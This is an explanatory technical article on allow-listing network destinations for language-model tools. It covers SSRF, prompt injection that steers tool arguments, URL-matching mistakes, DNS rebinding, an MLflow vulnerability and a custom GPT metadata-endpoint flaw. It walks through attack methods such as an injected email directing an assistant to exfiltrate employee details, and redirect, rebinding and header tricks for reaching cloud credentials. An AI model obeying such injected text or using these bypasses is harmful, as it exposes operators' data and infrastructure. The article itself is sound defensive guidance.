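# Allow-listing APIs and URLs for language-model tool use

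## How a language model comes to make network requests

An allow-list is a list of what a system permits; the system refuses everything else. For a language model with tools, the entries are websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program uses the functions of another. An entry may cover a whole site or a single endpoint, which is a network address where a service answers requests, such as one API path on one host. A model cannot contact these destinations itself, but it can cause a server to contact them, and text that the model reads along the way, such as a web page or an email, can influence where the server's requests go. That server can usually reach systems closed to outsiders, including databases, administration pages and, on a cloud machine, the service that issues the machine's temporary credentials. The allow-list is meant to prevent the model's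 tools from exposing those systems or leaking data that the model handles.

### From a question to a packet

A language model only produces output, mostly text, and ordinary software makes any network requests. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this exchange in five steps. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and descriptions of the tools it can use. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs the matching code with those arguments, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. Only the third step, running the code, reaches the outside network, and the model takes no part in it.

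Suppose a company runs an assistant with a tool called `fetch_page`, which takes a URL as its only argument. An employee asks whether a supplier has announced any delays. The model writes a tool call with the URL of the supplier's news page as the argument. It may have taken that URL from the question, its training, a search result or a page it read earlier, and the call doesn't record which. The application extracts the URL from the call and passes it to an HTTP library, the standard code programs use to fetch web pages.

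The library splits the URL into a scheme (`https`), which selects the protocol; a host (`news.supplier.example`), which names the machine; a port (443 unless the URL gives another), which selects a service on that machine; and a path (`/2026/delays`), which selects a resource. A query, after a question mark, can carry further values. Networks deliver packets to numeric IP addresses, so the library sends the host name to a resolver, which looks it up in the Domain Name System (DNS) and returns an address. The owner of the domain chooses that address and can change it at any time. The library then connects and sends the request. The server may return the page or a redirect, which gives another URL to fetch. Many libraries follow redirects automatically, without returning to the code that called them. The application then puts the text of the page into the model's next prompt, and the model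 writes its answer or another tool call.

How much freedom the model has in all this depends on how the developer defined the tool. OpenAI offers a strict setting under which arguments reliably fit the declared format, but a format that only says "string" admits every URL there is. The same guide recommends fixed sets of values where possible, and advises developers to let code fill in anything the application already knows. A tool built that way might accept only the words "orders" or "stock", with code that maps each word to a fixed address. The model then never writes a URL at all, which is about as strict as an allow-list gets. (The guide also describes an `allowed_tools` setting. That one restricts which tools the model may call, and has no bearing on where a permitted tool may connect.)

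### Whose authority the request carries

The company's server sends the request for the supplier's page, so the request carries the server's network address. If the tool's code attaches an API key, the key is the company's. The request does not include the employee's location or permissions unless a developer adds them. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, notes that the connection therefore appears to the receiving machine to come from a trusted internal source. A firewall that blocks outside access to an internal database offers little protection against requests from the server, because the server is already behind the firewall.

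*Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in MDN's web developer reference, gives the simplest example. A web application accepts the address of an image, fetches the image and returns it to the visitor. If a visitor instead supplies an address on the server's loopback interface, which a machine uses to connect to itself, the server fetches and returns content that the visitor could not reach directly. Even if the application withholds the reply, the visitor may learn something about what is at that address from the status code or response time.

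This flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and it lets an attacker make a server send a request to a destination its operator did not intend. The destinations of most concern are internal addresses, which work only from inside a machine or a private network. Services on loopback often have no authentication, according to *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024* (2024) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its ranking of web security risks. Their developers assumed that only the machine itself would call them. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) gave SSRF its own category in that ranking. The measured incidence was fairly low, at 2.72 per cent, but SSRF had come first in the organisation's survey of practitioners. The flaw persists, and GCVE's *CWE-918 Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed 6,658 such vulnerabilities in the summer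 of 2026.

The underlying problem is older than the web. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

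The compiler had authority from both its operator and its user, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. That makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. A server that fetches addresses on request is in the same position. Hardy also observes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when they gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, a fetch tool's code may be harmless in a test environment where it can reach nothing of value, then become a security hole when somebody deploys it inside a company network.

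Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the confused deputy problem. His access lists record who may use a file, whereas an allow-list records permitted destinations, but part of his warning still applies. An allow-list reduces the number of places where a deputy can misuse its authority. At any listed destination, the server still acts with its own credentials, no matter who prompted the request.

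### How someone else's text chooses the address

Unlike in the image example, where the attacker types the address, someone attacking a language model need not be a user. In prompt injection, text that the model reads acts as an instruction its user never gave. The text can be in a web page, an email or the output of another tool, and the model receives it in the same stream as everything else. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, concludes that anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the arguments of its tool calls, so the software that receives those arguments must treat them as untrusted. The document is an individual's draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards and has no official standing, but this conclusion follows from how tool calls work.

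An injected instruction can look like part of an ordinary email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email that outside researchers used to attack ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring, but partway through it claims that the assistant has full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. That result comes from one email and one user prompt, on a system that has since changed, so it isn't an estimate of present risk.

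OpenAI reports that filtering incoming text to remove malicious parts does not usually stop fully developed attacks of this kind, because the filter has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to recognise it. It recommends designing the system so that the damage stays limited even when the manipulation succeeds. An allow-list fits this recommendation because the software only compares a destination with a list. The result does not depend on whether the text is honest or whether an attacker wrote the instructions behind the request.

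### Reaching inward and sending outward

Two different harms can follow from an unwanted request, and they call for different defences.

In one case, the server contacts an internal system, and the reply or some effect of the request benefits someone who has no right to it. The usual example is reading a cloud machine's credentials. Another is changing a setting through an unprotected administration page.

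The other is exfiltration, the outward sending of data to a party not entitled to it. Most of the attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant pass a secret from a conversation to a third party. Such an attack may not need an upload tool, because a URL can hold data in its path or query. Even a tool that only fetches pages sends something each time it runs, and the server has the data as soon as the request arrives, regardless of what page it returns.

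To cause the inward harm, an attacker needs the server to reach one of a limited set of internal addresses. To cause the outward harm, they can use any public address they control, which looks like any other address on the internet. An attacker can also combine the two, using one request to read a secret and a second to send it out.

### Permitting a few or refusing a few

A deny-list, the reverse of an allow-list, names the destinations to refuse and permits all others. OWASP tells developers to enforce a URL's scheme, port and destination with an allow-list. It tells them not to rely on a deny-list or a regular expression (a text pattern) against SSRF, because attackers have tools and ready-made inputs for bypassing both. Hardy objects to having his compiler refuse the billing file by name, because the directory holds other sensitive files and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever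 a new one appeared. Users complain when a missing allow-list entry breaks a feature, but an attacker may well be the first to notice a missing deny-list entry.

The rule behind the allow-list applies well beyond web security. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its control SC-7(5), organisations deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception, so that only essential and approved connections remain. The rule covers inbound and outbound traffic, but only the outbound part is relevant to model tools. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, a third-party index that gives the rule in its previous wording, places it in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. NIST did not list SC-7(5) among the changes in its minor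 release of August 2025.

Current guidance still recommends deny-lists in some cases, including for model tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which programs called MCP servers offer tools to a model. A client that connects to an MCP server may first have to find out where to log in by fetching URLs that the server supplies. MCP's *Security best practices* advises clients running on servers to refuse private, loopback and link-local IP addresses at this step. (Link-local addresses work only within one network segment, and cloud providers put their metadata endpoints there.) It also advises developers against writing the check by hand, because the same IP address can be written in several ways and hand-written code tends to miss some of them. It recommends an allow-list for the schemes of login URLs, where very few values are acceptable.

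This conflicts with OWASP's advice less than it seems to. No one can list in advance every login service that a client meant to work with any MCP server will need, so the client has no list of allowed destinations to enforce. Internal address ranges are published and rarely change, so they suit a deny-list about as well as anything could. But even a perfect list of internal ranges would not stop exfiltration to an attacker's own server, which has an ordinary public address.

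An allow-list of destinations works when someone can list in advance every destination the task requires. It suits an assistant that checks stock, books couriers and queries a payment provider. It doesn't suit an assistant for open-ended web research, because users want pages that nobody has approved. That assistant needs at least a deny-list of internal addresses, and should preferably run on a machine that holds few credentials and shares its network with no valuable systems. Another control has to handle outgoing data. Refusing internal addresses is still worthwhile with an allow-list, in case an approved name resolves to one.

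### The argument for the control

An allow-list looks at destinations, so its protection depends on what counts as a match, where the connection really goes and what happens on arrival. The claim in its favour is conditional. An allow-list prevents unauthorised access through a model's tools if:

1. Each entry matches only what its approver meant. An entry for one supplier's site should not also admit a host with a similar name, or every other customer of the same hosting platform.
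2. The connection goes to the address that was checked. A name can resolve to one address during the check and another a moment later, and a redirect can lead from an approved URL to an unapproved one.
3. Every request is checked. That includes requests that no tool call mentions, such as those a tool makes for links it found in a page.
4. Nothing the model reads or writes can alter or avoid the check. A rule that exists only as a sentence in the model's prompt fails here, since injected text can compete with it.
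5. An approved destination does not pass requests or data on to an unapproved party.

An operator can test most of this on its own code and network. The operator has little control over what an approved site does with a request, and the company that runs the site may change that behavior without telling anyone.

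## Matching a request to an approved address and connecting to it

An allow-list entry is a short text string, but a request ends as a connection to a numeric address. The first two of the five conditions, on matching and on connecting, cover the steps in between. A few lines of code can make a sensible list fail either condition.

### What an entry can name

Entries differ in how much of a request they pin down. The examples below describe a supplier's stock service.

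| Entry names | Example | What it admits |
|---|---|---|
| A domain | `supplier.example` and all names under it | Every host the supplier runs under that domain, now or later |
| A wildcard | `*.supplier.example` | Every name below the domain, but usually not the domain itself |
| An exact host | `api.supplier.example` | Everything on that one host |
| Scheme and port | `https`, `api.supplier.example`, port 443 | Encrypted requests to one service on the host, and not, say, an administration page on another port |
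| A path | `https://api.supplier.example/v1/stock/` | One part of the service |
| A method | `GET` on that path | Requests to read stock levels, but not requests to change them |
| One exact URL | `https://api.supplier.example/v1/stock/today` | A single resource, with no query that the model could vary |

The method is the word at the start of an HTTP request that specifies the action the client is requesting. GET retrieves a resource, POST submits something and DELETE removes a resource. Servers follow these meanings only by convention, and many sites have links that change a setting when a program fetches them. An entry limited to GET therefore keeps a tool read-only as long as the service follows the convention.

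An exact URL is the most restrictive entry, but it suits few tools because most API calls need at least one variable value, such as an order number. A practical compromise is to fix the host, path and method and let the model supply one value that must fit a narrow format. A bare domain is the broadest entry, and its meaning varies by product. `supplier.example` covers every subdomain in some products but only that one host in others. An approver who assumes the wrong rule either breaks a feature or lets in hosts that nobody considered.

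Software can enforce a path or method entry only if it can read the path and method, and HTTPS encrypts both. The tool's own code can check them because it builds the request before encryption. A proxy that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it can read only the host and port. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe a system for testing coding agents that includes such a proxy. They accept this limit, noting that rules about individual requests would be more precise but would require the proxy to inspect the encrypted traffic.

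### Text that only looks like a match

The simplest way to compare a URL with an entry is to test whether the URL starts with the entry's text. Suppose the entry is `https://api.supplier.example`. The URL `https://api.supplier.example.other.example/` starts with the same characters, but its host belongs to whoever owns `other.example`. People read a URL from left to right, and paths do work that way, with each part narrowing the one before it. Host names run in the opposite direction. The owner of a domain controls every name to the left of it, so ownership depends on the end of the host name, and a prefix comparison may stop before it gets there. (CVE-2026-26019 is a case of this mistake in a web crawler.)

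A slash at the end of the entry prevents this, because it marks where the host ends. The comparison then also rejects some harmless URLs, such as one with a capital letter in the host or one that spells out port 443, and the next developer may loosen the check to let them through. Comparing the end of the host instead can approve the wrong domain, because `notsupplier.example` ends with `supplier.example` but is a separate domain with a different owner.

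The fix is to parse the URL first, then compare its host with the approved host one label at a time, where labels are the parts separated by dots. The checking code and the HTTP library must also parse the URL the same way. For instance, a URL can include a user name before the host, and a check that mistakes the user name for the host can approve a connection to a different host. It is safest to parse the URL once, reject it if it contains a user name, and build the outgoing request from the parsed parts. The library then never receives the original text, so it cannot parse it differently.

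### The rules of one published list

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete allow-list and the exact rule for matching requests against it, which few products provide. The researchers measured how twelve coding agents coped with the restrictions that companies place on software. Under the strictest setting, all outgoing traffic went through a proxy with a fixed list of 205 domains. The researchers adapted the list from the default for Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's coding agent, and added one endpoint for whichever vendor's agent was running.

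An entry without a wildcard matches only that exact host. An entry that begins with `*.` matches subdomains at any depth but not the domain itself, so the list has separate entries for `openrouter.ai` and `*.openrouter.ai`. If a host matches no entry, the proxy returns a bare HTTP 403 ("forbidden").

The entries for Datadog, a monitoring company, make good test cases. `*.datadoghq.com` covers `http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com`, which is two levels down. It does not cover `datadoghq.com`, and the proxy refuses that host because it has no separate entry. The wildcard also does not cover `browser-intake-us5-datadoghq.com`, which is a different domain because it has a hyphen where a subdomain would have a dot, so the list names that host separately. A proxy that only checked whether a host ends in `datadoghq.com` would admit it without an entry, along with any other domain that somebody registered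 with the same ending.

Whether an asterisk matches subdomains at any depth is worth checking in each product's documentation. In TLS certificates, which prove a site's identity for HTTPS, an asterisk stands for exactly one label, and an administrator used to certificates may expect the same of an allow-list. Under that rule, `*.datadoghq.com` would not match `http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com`.

About fifteen of the 205 entries are wildcards, and what each one admits depends on who can obtain a name under the domain. One organisation controls the names under `ubuntu.com`. But Amazon's cloud gives names under `amazonaws.com` to its customers' storage and to the machines they rent, so `*.amazonaws.com` admits any customer's machine, including one an attacker has just rented. The supplier's approver may have intended to allow only a single storage bucket.

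Davidovich and colleagues used this breadth themselves when they wrote solutions to show that their tasks could still be solved under the restrictions. The list has no entry for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so one solution downloaded identical copies of a model's files from Hugging Face's older storage under `amazonaws.com`. Another downloaded protein structures from an archive in Amazon's storage because the list excluded the protein database's own interface. Both downloads were harmless and within the rules. But anyone who had left Hugging Face off the list to keep its files out would have failed, because a wildcard meant for something else allowed access to them.

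Exact hosts can have the same weakness. `raw.githubusercontent.com` is a single host, but it serves files for every GitHub user. One of the solutions obtained an image dataset there after the list excluded the dataset's usual source.

The allow-list entry for a shared platform depends on where the platform puts the customer's name. If the name is part of the host, as with many storage services, the entry can give the full host of one bucket. If the name is in the path, the entry also needs a path, and the enforcement point needs access to the unencrypted request. Browser makers rely on a Public Suffix List, which records domains under which unrelated parties hold names. A tool for editing allow-lists could warn approvers whenever a wildcard covers one of these domains.

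### The check, in order

Matching checks only names. To verify the connection too, the software has to use the result of that check when it connects. A full check has seven steps.

1. Parse the URL into scheme, host, port, path and query. Refuse it if it does not parse cleanly.
2. Normalise the parts. Put the host in lower case, drop a final dot, convert non-Latin names to the form that DNS uses, fill in the default port, and work out any `..` steps in the path.
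3. Match the parts against the list, and refuse the request if no entry fits.
4. Resolve the host name, and keep every address that comes back.
5. Refuse the request if any of those addresses is internal.
6. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, without looking the name up again.
7. If the reply is a redirect, treat the new URL as a new request and go back to step 1.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because looking up a name can send it to a name server that the domain's owner runs, and the name's labels can hold data. A checker that resolved names before consulting the list could therefore leak a secret through a request that it then refused.

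Step 5 uses the word "any" because a host can have several addresses, and an HTTP library may try them in turn until one accepts the connection. One internal address among five public ones is enough for a request to reach an internal machine.

Step 6 causes trouble in practice because replacing the host name in the URL with the numeric address makes HTTPS connections fail, since the site's certificate is issued for the host name. The right way is to connect to the chosen address but keep the host name for the certificate check and the request itself. Some libraries make this easy, while others need a custom connection class. Developers may be tempted to switch off certificate checking instead, but that would let an impostor answer the request.

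For step 7, the developer has to turn off automatic redirects or send every new connection through the same checker. A limit on the number of redirects stops two sites from redirecting the tool back and forth forever. At each redirect, the code should also decide again whether to attach an API key, because a key meant for one host shouldn't be sent to another.

Suppose the company's list allows GET requests to `https://news.supplier.example/2026/` and `https://files.supplier.example/`. Names ending in `.example` are reserved for documentation, as are the IP addresses below that begin with 192.0.2 and 198.51.100. These IP addresses stand in for ordinary public ones, although a strict checker would refuse them in practice.

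The model first requests `https://News.Supplier.example/2026/delays`. The checker puts the host in lower case, fills in port 443 and finds that the URL matches the first entry. The name resolves to 192.0.2.10, which is not an internal address. The tool connects to 192.0.2.10, confirms that the certificate is for `news.supplier.example`, and gets the page.

Next the model requests `https://news.supplier.example.other.example/2026/delays`, an address it found in an email. The last two labels of the host are `other.example`, and no entry covers that domain. The checker rejects the request at step 3 without looking up the host name.

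The third request is for `https://news.supplier.example/2026/prices`. It passes every step, but the supplier's server replies with a redirect to `https://files.supplier.example/prices.pdf`. The checker starts again with the new URL. The URL fits the second entry, so the checker resolves the name and receives two addresses, 198.51.100.7 and 10.0.0.7. Addresses that begin with 10 are private, so the checker refuses the request at step 5. The supplier may have published an address from its own office network by mistake, but every private network can reuse the same numbers, so 10.0.0.7 might be the payroll server on the company's network. The checker therefore refuses whether the supplier was careless or hostile.

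### Between the check and the connection

In a lot of code, steps 4 and 6 look up the name separately. A checking function resolves the name, approves the addresses and discards them. The HTTP library then resolves the name again. If the answer changes in the meantime, the tool connects to an address that nobody checked. Programmers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, and it also occurs in file systems and other places where software checks something and then fetches it again by name.

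In DNS rebinding, an attacker who owns a domain returns a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second. DNS answers carry a time limit for reuse, which the attacker can set close to zero so that the second lookup fetches a new answer. An allow-list of names reduces the number of people who can do this, because the attacker must control the DNS records of an approved name. But if a wildcard entry covers a domain where strangers can point names at any address, they have that control.

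MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning models and agents, had this gap until version 3.15.0. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, was in its webhooks, which are URLs that a server notifies when something happens, such as the registration of a new model. MLflow's function for testing a webhook sent a trial notification and showed the caller the reply. No language model was involved, but like a fetch tool, the code accepted a URL from an untrusted source, checked it and sent a request.

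MLflow did not validate webhook URLs at all before version 3.9.0, according to *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The developers then added a check, but it covered only the original URL, according to *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The delivery code still followed redirects, and it resolved the host name again instead of reusing the address that had passed the check.

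Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, which reproduces MLflow's own advisory, describes the check in more detail. Added in version 3.10.0, it accepted only `https` URLs by default, resolved the host, and rejected it if any of its addresses was not public, so it did steps 4 and 5 properly. The delivery code repeated the check immediately before sending. The protection still failed because the HTTP library received a name instead of an address. Running the check later shortens the gap between the check and the connection, but the gap closes only when both use the same address.

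According to the advisory, redirects are the reliable way past the check, and DNS rebinding is the second. A redirect does not depend on timing. The attacker's server passes the check because its address really is public, then redirects the request to an internal server. The `https` rule was not applied to redirects either, so they could lead to a plain `http` address. For some redirect codes, the library fetched the new address with GET, and the test function returned the contents to the caller. Other codes preserve the original POST and its body, so an attacker could also have sent commands to internal management services, though without seeing the replies.

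A default MLflow server required no login for any of this. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849*, the master record for the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) dates the affected versions from 3.3.0. The person who reported the flaw confirmed the redirect route on version 3.13.0, using a stand-in secret on the same machine because no cloud deployment was available. That test proves that the server would fetch and reveal an internal page, and nothing in the code would have treated a real cloud credential differently.

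In 3.15.0, after the library connects but before it sends anything over TLS or HTTP, it gets the address at the other end from the operating system and drops the connection if that address is not public. This prevents rebinding because no further lookup happens after the check. It also covers redirects, since each one opens a new connection through the same code. This differs slightly from step 6 above, where the software connects to an address it has already checked. With MLflow's method, the server completes the opening exchange with the internal machine before it disconnects. This may reveal that something is listening there, but the server sends it no request.

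A tool with an allow-list could not simply copy this repair. MLflow's code checks whether an address is public, so a redirect to an attacker's public server still passes. That is acceptable for webhooks, because their users are supposed to be able to name any public site. An allow-listed tool has to put the redirect's host through step 3 again. A check on the connected address can't do this unless the code passes the hostname to it.

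The check on the connected address could also be bypassed. Some IPv6 addresses contain an address from the older IPv4 system so that traffic can pass between the two. The repaired code checked only the IPv6 address and allowed it because it was public, but the network might then translate it into the internal IPv4 address it contained. Endor Labs lists four independent reports of such bypasses. Version 3.16.0, in September 2026, extracts the embedded address and checks it. MCP's guidance advises against hand-written checks because of the same problem, that one address can be written in several ways.

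Attackers used the flaw soon after it became public. A researcher first reported it privately to MLflow on 12 June 2026, and two weeks later a second researcher, who had found it independently, described it in a public issue. The CVE record appeared on 17 August. Two days later, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026), the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it reserves for flaws with evidence of real attacks. The advisory does not identify the victims or which of the two routes the attackers took.

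### When the names disagree

A proxy is well suited to steps 4 to 6 because it makes the outside connection itself. The program behind it requests a host by name, and the proxy resolves the name, checks the resulting address and connects to it, which leaves no second lookup for the program to exploit.

HTTPS adds another name to compare. When a program starts an encrypted connection, its first message normally includes the unencrypted name of the host it wants, so that a machine serving many sites can choose the right certificate. In an ordinary program, this TLS server name matches the host it gave the proxy. A program under an attacker's influence might ask the proxy for an approved host and then put a different one in the TLS message. Large hosting networks serve thousands of sites from shared addresses, so the connection could reach an unapproved site even though the proxy connected to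 an approved address.

The proxy in SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues built, refuses a connection if the approved name resolves to an internal address or if the TLS server name points to a different host. The paper concludes that an approved name therefore cannot hide another destination, which is true of the names the proxy can see. However, the encrypted HTTP request also states a host, and some hosting networks have in the past used that name to decide which site should answer. Only a proxy that decrypts the traffic could compare it with the approved name and the TLS server name.

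SplitBench also uses firewall rules on the machine that runs it to stop the proxy from reaching private address ranges or the machine itself, so an error in the proxy's own address check would not be enough to expose the internal network.

The paper's adversarial tests provide little evidence of how well the proxy would withstand attack, because the researchers told the attacking model to leave the proxy alone in all 360 attempts. Without that instruction, the model's safeguards stopped it from working. The researchers reviewed the proxy's code separately. Davidovich and colleagues tested their own proxy more directly. It rechecks resolved addresses so that an approved domain cannot lead to a private range or the metadata endpoint. Before every run, automatic probes tried to get out by numeric address, through other ports and from child processes. If a required probe failed, the team discarded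 the attempt and started again in a fresh environment. The probes confirm that the rules were active and that a few known bypasses did not work. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents and made no claim about how much security they added.

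## Internal services and cloud metadata endpoints

A list of public hosts already blocks any URL that contains an internal address, because no entry matches it. Step 5 of the seven-step check is a separate rule against internal addresses. It covers research tools that have no list and requests that get past the list, for instance because an approved name resolves to a private address.

Mistakes also tend to do more harm inside the network. A request to the wrong public site usually returns a page anyone could read. Many internal services act on any request that reaches them, so a mistaken request can return customer records or restart a server. On a cloud machine, the metadata endpoint, which is an internal address, returns credentials.

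### The ranges to refuse

The number after the slash in an address range is how many leading bits stay fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address from 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255.

| Range | IPv4 | IPv6 | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 | Services on the same machine, such as databases, caches and administration pages |
| Private | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | fc00::/7 | Other machines and containers on the company's network |
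| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | Devices on the same network segment, and the IPv4 metadata endpoints of the large cloud providers |

Hand-written code often refuses only 127.0.0.1, but on Linux the whole 127.0.0.0/8 range leads back to the same machine, and so does 0.0.0.0.

A rule that refuses only link-local addresses would let through the IPv6 metadata endpoints of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Both providers, like Microsoft's Azure, use the link-local address 169.254.169.254 in IPv4. But AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* lists its IPv6 endpoint as fd00:ec2::254, and Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* lists Google's as fd20:ce::254, both in the private range. The exposure is limited, since AWS leaves its IPv6 endpoint off until an operator enables it and Google offers its own only on machines without IPv4.

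Azure's WireServer, which helps set up virtual machines and their credentials, is at 168.63.129.16. This address is in a public range, so the standard blocked ranges don't cover it. The metadata service was also unofficially reachable there until a change that Lahoti (2024) announced for mid-2025 in *Azure IMDS (Instance Metadata Service) calls to 168.63.129.16 blocked after July 1st*. A check that accepts every public address will accept this one, so operators on Azure have to add it to the refused addresses by hand.

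Some products also block hostnames. One is LibreChat, an open-source chat application that connects models to tools. Its *Actions Object Structure* describes default rules that block the IPv4 ranges in the table, names ending in `.internal`, `.local` or `.localhost`, and common service names such as `redis` and `postgres`, which containers often use to find each other. Blocking names catches careless requests early, but it can't replace the check on the resolved address. For example, Google's metadata server has the name `metadata.google.internal` but also `metadata.goog`, which matches none of those endings.

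Operators who want a tool to reach one internal service can use LibreChat's `allowedAddresses` setting. Each entry exempts a single private host on a single port, and the setting rejects whole ranges. LibreChat recommends numeric addresses because an exemption for a name applies to whatever private address the name resolves to later. The documentation's examples of valid entries include the metadata endpoint on port 80, which probably no model tool should be allowed to reach.

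### What a metadata endpoint returns

Software on a cloud machine often needs credentials for other cloud services, such as storage. Developers once had to copy long-lived keys onto the machine, where the keys could leak. The metadata endpoint removed that need. An operator assigns the machine an identity (a role in AWS, a managed identity in Azure or a service account in Google Cloud) with certain permissions. Any program on the machine can then request temporary credentials with those permissions from the endpoint.

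The metadata endpoint generally doesn't check which program is making a request. According to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*, any process that can query the metadata URL can read every value on the server. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* warns that the service is open to all processes on the machine and should not hold sensitive data, yet programs obtain access tokens through the service's own identity category.

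A stolen token works until it expires, after about an hour in Google's example. By default, it carries all the scopes (categories of permitted access) that the operator gave the machine. A program can ask for a token with fewer scopes, and an operator can make the server honour such requests automatically. A narrower token limits the damage if it leaks, but this does little against request forgery, because an attacker can leave out the parameter that limits the scopes and receive a token with all of them.

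The best-known theft of this kind happened in 2019 at Capital One, a US bank. An outsider sent requests through a misconfigured web application firewall to an AWS machine's metadata endpoint and obtained the credentials for the machine's role. The outsider then copied data on about 106 million people from the bank's storage. AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service later that year.

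### The AWS session token and hop limit

Under the first version, IMDSv1, a program can read metadata with a plain GET request to the right URL. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the step added in the second version, IMDSv2. The program first sends a PUT request with a header that sets the session length, up to six hours. The endpoint returns a secret token, which the program must include in a header on every later request.

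AWS chose PUT because websites and browsers rarely use it. The company examined third-party web application firewalls and their common misconfigurations, and found that the vast majority did not let PUT requests through. The endpoint also does not issue a token if the request has an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add to record the original caller. The session token works only on the machine where the session began. The role's credentials do not have that restriction by default, so an attacker who reads them can usually use them elsewhere.

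The hop limit controls how far the session token can travel. Every IP packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. AWS originally sent the token in packets with a counter of 1, which reach programs on the machine but nothing beyond it. AWS did this to keep the token from leaving machines misconfigured as open routers or firewalls.

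The hop limit also affects containers. A container with its own network is usually one hop away from the machine that hosts it, so with a limit of 1 it can't get a token, even if it needs one. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* therefore tells operators to set the limit to 2 on machines that will host containers. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives 2 as the default for Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's operating system image. An operator who runs a fetch tool in a container on that image may believe that the hop limit protects the credentials, but the default was chosen so that containers can reach them.

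IMDSv2 helps only if the operator requires it. If the token is optional, the machine still answers IMDSv1 requests, and an attacker will send those. A setting at launch overrides the account's default, which overrides the machine image's. If none of the three is set, both versions work. An operator can use account-level enforcement to block the launch of any machine that permits IMDSv1. AWS also marks each set of credentials with the IMDS version that issued it, so a storage bucket's access policy can reject credentials that came through IMDSv1.

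### Required headers on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure and Google Cloud require a single fixed header and no session. Azure answers only requests that contain `Metadata: true` and have no `X-Forwarded-For` header. Google requires `Metadata-Flavor: Google` and, according to *The Default Toxic Combination of GCP Compute Engine Instances* by the security vendor Tenable, also rejects requests with `X-Forwarded-For`. The required header values are public and the same for everyone, but the check works because a program that has been tricked into fetching a URL will not normally add the header.

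Google also has an HTTPS metadata endpoint in preview, for machines with certain hardware-style security features. It requires a client certificate, which a simple fetch tool would not present. But the HTTP endpoint returns the same data, so the HTTPS endpoint doesn't stop forged requests while both are available.

### The custom GPT case, check by check

In November 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's custom GPTs that got past Azure's header requirement. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. A feature called Actions lets the user describe an outside API in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing an API's addresses and parameters, and OpenAI's servers then call that API. *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* (SecurityWeek) and *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT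 Actions* (Underhill, 2025) both report the case.

The feature accepted any API URL that used `https`. This requirement blocked direct requests to the metadata endpoint, which Azure offers only over unencrypted HTTP. However, OpenAI's servers applied the rule only to the URL that the user entered, and then followed an outside server's redirect to an `http` address.

The request now reached the metadata endpoint, but Azure rejected it because it lacked a required header. Many APIs require a key in a custom header, so the interface's authentication settings let users choose both the header's name and its value. Krut used these settings to add the header Azure required, and the endpoint responded.

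The reply exposed the machine's metadata and a valid token for Azure's management API. SecurityWeek writes that the token could have given access to the cloud infrastructure OpenAI used, and Underhill calls the token privileged. Neither article reports that Krut tried to use it, so the extent of its access is not public. OpenAI received the report through its bug bounty programme, rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly, but neither article describes the patch.

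The interface had a "Test" button that sent the request straight from OpenAI's servers, so no model had to write a tool call. This was a conventional web flaw in a feature built for a language model, and telling the model where it could connect would not have prevented it.

Checking either the connected address or the redirect would have stopped the request. The user had entered the key for one host, but the server sent it to another after the redirect. Many HTTP libraries remove the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect changes the host, but keep headers with other names. A smaller fix would have been for OpenAI's code to drop the custom header too, and Azure would then have refused the request again.

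### When the caller can choose the headers

A required header protects an endpoint only from callers who cannot set their own headers. AWS explained in 2019 that it had not settled for a fixed header because it had found many SSRF flaws that let the attacker set arbitrary headers as well as the URL.

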